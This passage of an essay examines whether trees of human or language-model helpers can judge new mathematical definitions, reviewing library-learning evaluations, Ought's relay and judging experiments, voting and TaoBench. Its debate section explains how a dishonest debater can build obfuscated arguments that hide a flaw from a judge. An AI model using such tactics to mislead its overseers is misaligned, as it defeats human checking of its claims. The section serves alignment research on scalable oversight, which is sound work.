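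None of these scores directly measures whether a new concept helps anyone solve a given problem. In library learning, a program works on a series of tasks, saves parts of its solutions as named routines, and can use them in later tasks. These routines are definitions in the logical sense, which makes library learning the closest thing to a working subtask test.

A basic difficulty has been known since the 1980s, when Steven Minton studied PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from the problems it solved. PRODIGY had to check its rules against each new situation, and with enough rules this took longer than the search they saved. This became known as the utility problem. Minton's remedy was to keep a rule only if

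average saving × frequency of use > average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves ten seconds whenever it applies, but it applies in only one situation out of 200, and checking it takes 0.1 seconds each time. The rule saves an average of 0.05 seconds per situation, which is less than the time spent checking it, so PRODIGY should discard it. If a definition were relevant to every problem in the test set, a subtask test would not measure the time that helpers with other problems waste reading it.

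DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, uses compression to decide which routines to keep in its library. It solves the tasks it can, then looks for patterns that recur in the solutions, rewriting the solutions where necessary to expose the repetition. It adds a routine if doing so shortens the library and solutions combined, then tries the tasks again with the larger library. Later routines can use earlier ones, so the library can build up concepts in layers. The selection is based on tasks already solved, but the next round gives some evidence about whether a routine helps with others.

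Language models seemed to make this approach much more powerful, and several papers reported that their systems solved more problems with a library. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two of these systems used what they had learned.

LEGO-Prover proves theorems in the formal language Isabelle and saves lemmas as it goes. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas while working on olympiad-level problems, but only 1,233 of them were among the inputs to the successful final attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for the lemmas' names, in case the model had changed the wording, and found only six used twice.

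The lemmas might still have helped indirectly, as examples of how to write a proof. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On a sample of 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer than before. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. It makes 15 attempts at each question and takes a majority vote. Five attempts use a function from the library, five create a new function, and five ignore the library. Its final libraries contained 15 learned functions. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had TroVE make the same number of attempts without using the library, its accuracy on number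 theory questions rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

They think the systems improved mainly by correcting their own mistakes and taking majority votes over many attempts. A subtask test could similarly credit a definition for an improvement it didn't cause, so the tree should record whether the helpers' solutions use the definition, as well as how long the helpers took.

The lack of reuse doesn't show that good definitions are useless, or that programs can't recognise them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that even an excellent library is useless to a weak reasoner. TroVE ran on a small model with seven billion parameters, and today's models might make better use of a library. The questions may also have offered few chances for reuse, since they were very varied and standard Python libraries already covered much of what they had in common.

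*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up led by Berlot-Attwell, made the comparison stricter by counting the computation used for the library. LEGO-Prover did no better than simple prompting with the same amount of computation. The researchers wrote that they knew of no other work on such libraries that had controlled for computation.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a library raises this to 8% but doubles the compute each attempt takes. After 20 attempts, the system's chance of success is 81% with the library and 64% without it. But the compute for 20 attempts without the library is enough for only ten with it, so at equal compute the library lowers the chance of success from 64% to 57%.

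*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TroVE, and suggests that using the same computation for more attempts with a plain model can sometimes match or beat building a toolbox. It also cites a 2024 study by Li and Ellis, who found that fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it many times beat two other library-learning methods. Ellis was the lead author of DreamCoder, so some of the doubt comes from within library-learning research.

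These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that solving many problems will automatically produce useful concepts, but they are less discouraging about judging concepts. Measuring reuse and comparing systems at equal computation showed that most of the saved routines contributed little, even though the systems' own accuracy figures had suggested otherwise. Both checks consist of many small comparisons that a tree could divide up. Nobody has shown with these systems that the same checks would identify a definition that later proved important, because the libraries contained so few definitions worth identifying.

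### New concepts in the AI mathematics of 2026

AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, but this hasn't necessarily made them better at forming concepts. Gangloff cites the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and an internal OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians have checked the disproof. Gangloff thinks the systems worked within a "relatively fixed conceptual framework" towards goals that people had already stated, and that models have not yet mastered producing meaningful new premises.

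This is one mathematician's assessment, and the tasks explain part of it. Disproving an Erdős conjecture requires answering a question in the terms Erdős used, and formalising a known theorem is mostly a matter of translating existing definitions. A new concept would have helped little with either task, so these successes are weak evidence about whether the systems could find a good one. A long proof may also introduce definitions that turn out to be useful elsewhere, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

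Gangloff expects choosing among ideas, conjectures and lemmas to become the bottleneck, because AI systems already produce them faster than anyone can read them. If these systems start to produce definitions as quickly, mathematicians will have to judge most of those definitions before anyone has used them.

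## Experiments that divided the work among people or models

An HCH tree could take over some of this judging if its helpers can do it in small pieces. Since 2018, researchers have run several experiments in which each person or language model handled only a small part of a task. The experiments described here show how divided work goes wrong, and a subtask test could go wrong in many of the same ways, though none of them had workers find out how fruitful a definition was.

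### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought had people write programs in relay. In an update that December, Ought (2018) called the project a way to explore how people break up problems when the software doesn't force them to ask and answer sub-questions. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) described the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a whole problem.

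The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes and about seven players per problem. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. In the discussion under the post, Goldhaber added that the experiment hadn't been very informative, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results.

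One problem passed through 41 players with a mistake in a single line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. This participant made the most progress when the notes ended with a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

The players already knew what a prime was, and an earlier player had worked out that a primality test would help. So the person who wrote the test was given the concept and didn't have to judge it. Players could introduce new concepts, but the experiment didn't measure whether the next player could tell a good one from a bad one.

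Goldhaber also mentioned a study in which people took turns improving how they used a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. A definition might likewise keep a helper from finding a better approach.

### From dividing answers to dividing judgments

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to divide up the work of producing an answer to asking them to divide up the work of judging one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Experts and AI systems can sometimes produce good answers already, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Dividing up the production of any interesting answer had also required extremely large trees.

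In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

These trees became very large too. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the top judge still had no answer. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies people used relied on the rules of the game or on features of music reviews. Ought's staff decided to design the strategies themselves.

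Ought (2020) reported a simpler experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought typically limited the quotations a judge could read to 200 characters on each side. An argument passed only if every step seemed likely enough.

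The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With two levels of evidence, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With one level, it accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Of the claims accepted at two levels, 91% were true with these cut-offs, but only 60% were with some others. Ought concluded that the method can detect some bad arguments but is brittle, and that the results don't show whether the second level of evidence helped.

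Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted and found that in eight of them, the judges had overlooked a lack of evidence for part of the claim. Judges also sometimes rejected true claims because the evidence was spread over too much text. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without writing any single sentence that proves it is.

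A definition's value can also come from small savings in hundreds of proofs. If the tree rejects a case whenever one step is weak, it will reject many good definitions. A subtask test avoids this by adding up the savings. Ought's judges worked with everyday concepts, such as a film's politics, and never had to decide whether a concept was worth having.

### A million moves without a mistake

Language models can supply far more workers than Ought could recruit, but their errors add up. In an early test, described in a post also titled *Factored Cognition* on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic one step at a time. It got 66% of the problems right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. It still did much better than when it answered directly, which gave 15%, 4% and 2%.

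Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting can keep such errors under control. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

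A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move separately. It received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the winner is right with probability

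*p*^*k* / ( *p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k* )

Suppose *p* is 99.9%. With one vote per move, the system has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

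Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers in this experiment the strategy, the division into steps and the notation for positions, leaving them only the individual moves to work out. They distinguish between having insights and carrying out a plan, and say that they tested only the second. The result therefore suggests that models could handle the routine parts of a subtask test, such as working out the colours of two million squares, but it is not evidence that they can recognise a good concept.

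Voting also lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct verdict to about 23%. This could easily happen with definitions, because copies of one person or model share prejudices about unfamiliar concepts.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version in which some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and others voted on which proposal to use. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to having workers judge an idea before they use it. But people have known good ways to break up multiplication for centuries, so a model can recognise one without assessing anything new.

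### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Checking every step works when there are enough resources to do it. In a debate, the judge sees only a few steps and relies on the opponent to find the bad one. Barnes and Christiano described how this fails in their 2020 post *Debate update*. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there must be one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

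Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number that nobody is known to have factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which, for any X, could use that ability to factor the number.

A proposer can hide a flaw in the case for a definition in the same way. Suppose an enormous board has rows and columns numbered from 1 to RSA-2048. It is coloured like a chessboard, except that, outside the first row and first column, a black square becomes white if its row number times its column number equals RSA-2048. The proposer claims that every domino on this board covers one black square and one white one.

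The claim is false. RSA-2048 is odd, so its factors are odd too, and the squares that changed colour were originally black. All their neighbours are white, so a domino there covers two white squares. But an opponent would have to factor RSA-2048 to point to such a domino. Helpers who check dominoes one at a time could continue for the lifetime of the universe without finding one.

A judge would probably be suspicious of the strange exception in this definition, just as Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through the original example. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. Their method for constructing such an argument is to choose a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, argue for it, and repeat. Claims about what a definition will make possible are well suited to this method. Suppose a proposer makes ten independent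 claims, such as that the definition will simplify a certain theory or that an open problem reduces to an easier one, and each has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, but an opponent may be unable to say which are false.

The damage a hidden flaw does depends on the structure of the case. Suppose a case for a definition has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the steps are lemmas in a proof of a great theorem, and the theorem is the only reason to adopt the definition, the whole case fails. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If the steps are 1,000 separate savings of about the same size, losing one changes the total by about 0.1%. Barnes and Christiano think we can trust an argument if it is small enough to check or if only a large number of flaws could make it wrong. A sum of many savings meets the second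 condition. Breaking the proof into a tree with a node for each lemma would also expose its flaw, so the danger is greatest for cases that are too long to check in full or too informal to break into exact steps.

Barnes and Christiano also worry that experts may trust a good concept because of experience, with no explicit argument behind it. Such concepts make experts' arguments much shorter. If the judge lacks that experience, an honest expert has to justify the concept or argue at great length without it. A mathematician who has used a definition for years could be right that it is fruitful and still lose the debate. In a subtask test, helpers use the definition instead of arguing about it, which avoids part of this problem, but they still have to learn it.

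### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around hidden flaws. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability without having to say which is false. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

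In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of about 50%. Alice can't show that either probability is too low without knowing something about the factors, so her argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average with computation comparable to hers. Their proof assumes idealised players and treats the judge's answers to the simplest questions as correct.

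An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true. She needs to find only one stable way of breaking up the claim. If every efficient way is unstable, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from a dishonest one. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the current authors found and corrected.

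The two cases for a definition differ in this respect. Suppose Bob lowers the probability of each of the 1,000 steps from 100% to 99.9%. If the steps are lemmas that must all be true, and their errors are independent, the probability that the proof is sound drops to 37%. If the steps are separate savings, the expected total falls by only 0.1%. Prover-estimator debate would suit a definition that helps a little in many places. It would tend to reject one whose value depends on a long and delicate chain of reasoning, unless a computer could check the whole chain. For both kinds of definition, the judge still has to know which problems matter.

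### The same mathematics in unfamiliar definitions

A sum of savings is robust to a few bad measurements, but not to a bias that pushes all of them in the same direction. Experiments with automated provers suggest that there would be such a bias.

Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, gave provers 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which he has translated into Lean. Tao builds many concepts from scratch instead of using Mathlib's definitions. For example, he defines his own natural numbers, and *m* ≤ *n* means that *n* = *m* + *a* for some natural number *a*. Taylor and colleagues restated each exercise with Mathlib's definitions, and experts checked that the two versions were mathematically equivalent. The provers had mostly trained on Mathlib. With each textbook version, they also received the definitions needed to state it.

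| Model | Attempts per exercise | Solved with textbook definitions | Solved with Mathlib definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41% | 69% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 128 | 38% | 55% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37% | 71% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49% | 73% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46% | 61% |
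| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47% | 70% |

On average, the specialised provers in the first five rows solved 26 percentage points fewer exercises with the textbook definitions than with Mathlib's. There was almost no gap (67% against 68%) on the 35 exercises that needed no new definitions. On the 34 that needed at least ten, the provers solved 6% with the textbook definitions and 53% with Mathlib's.

The provers had to use the definitions they were given, and nobody asked them which were better. But the experiment is very close to a subtask test, since the same provers tried the same problems with different definitions. If a tree used the results to judge the definitions, Tao's would rank much lower than Mathlib's. Tao chose many of his to make the ideas clear to students, so the ranking would reflect how well the definitions suit these provers.

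Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, but missing lemmas probably contribute too. Mathlib has many proved facts about its own concepts, while the textbook versions came with only what was needed to state the exercise. One exercise asks for a proof that if a property holds for *n* and passes from each number to the one before it, it holds for every number up to *n*. The largest specialised prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's, for which it would have had to prove basic facts about addition and order first.

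Unfamiliar definitions aren't always harder to use. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved a theorem about limits in 2 of 128 attempts with Tao's definition, which states the permitted errors explicitly. It had no successes with Mathlib's more abstract definition. Two successes are too few to show much, but they fit the mathematicians' remark that the better definition depends on the task.

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle new definitions better. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro already had smaller gaps, about 13 and 15 points, though they made only eight attempts at each exercise.

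This is the same bias that made a new definition look slower than the methods Hugh had used for years, and with workers like these it could easily outweigh a real benefit. A definition that would eventually let provers solve ten percentage points more problems could still show a loss of 16 points if its unfamiliarity lowers their results by 26. A slight variation on a known concept would avoid most of that penalty and could score higher while being less useful. Neither retesting nor voting would remove the penalty, and it is likely to be especially large for a new theory with ten definitions that depend on each other. If workers solve only 6% of the problems with such a package, the test can't provide much evidence about which packages are better.

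A tree could reduce the bias by comparing new definitions with each other rather than with the old vocabulary, and by supplying each with a similar number of proved lemmas. It could also measure the penalty with a control, such as Mathlib's definition of a limit with all the names changed, rewritten in an unusual form and given without its lemmas. If provers do as badly with this disguised definition as with Tao's, their poor results are no reason to think Tao's definition less fruitful.
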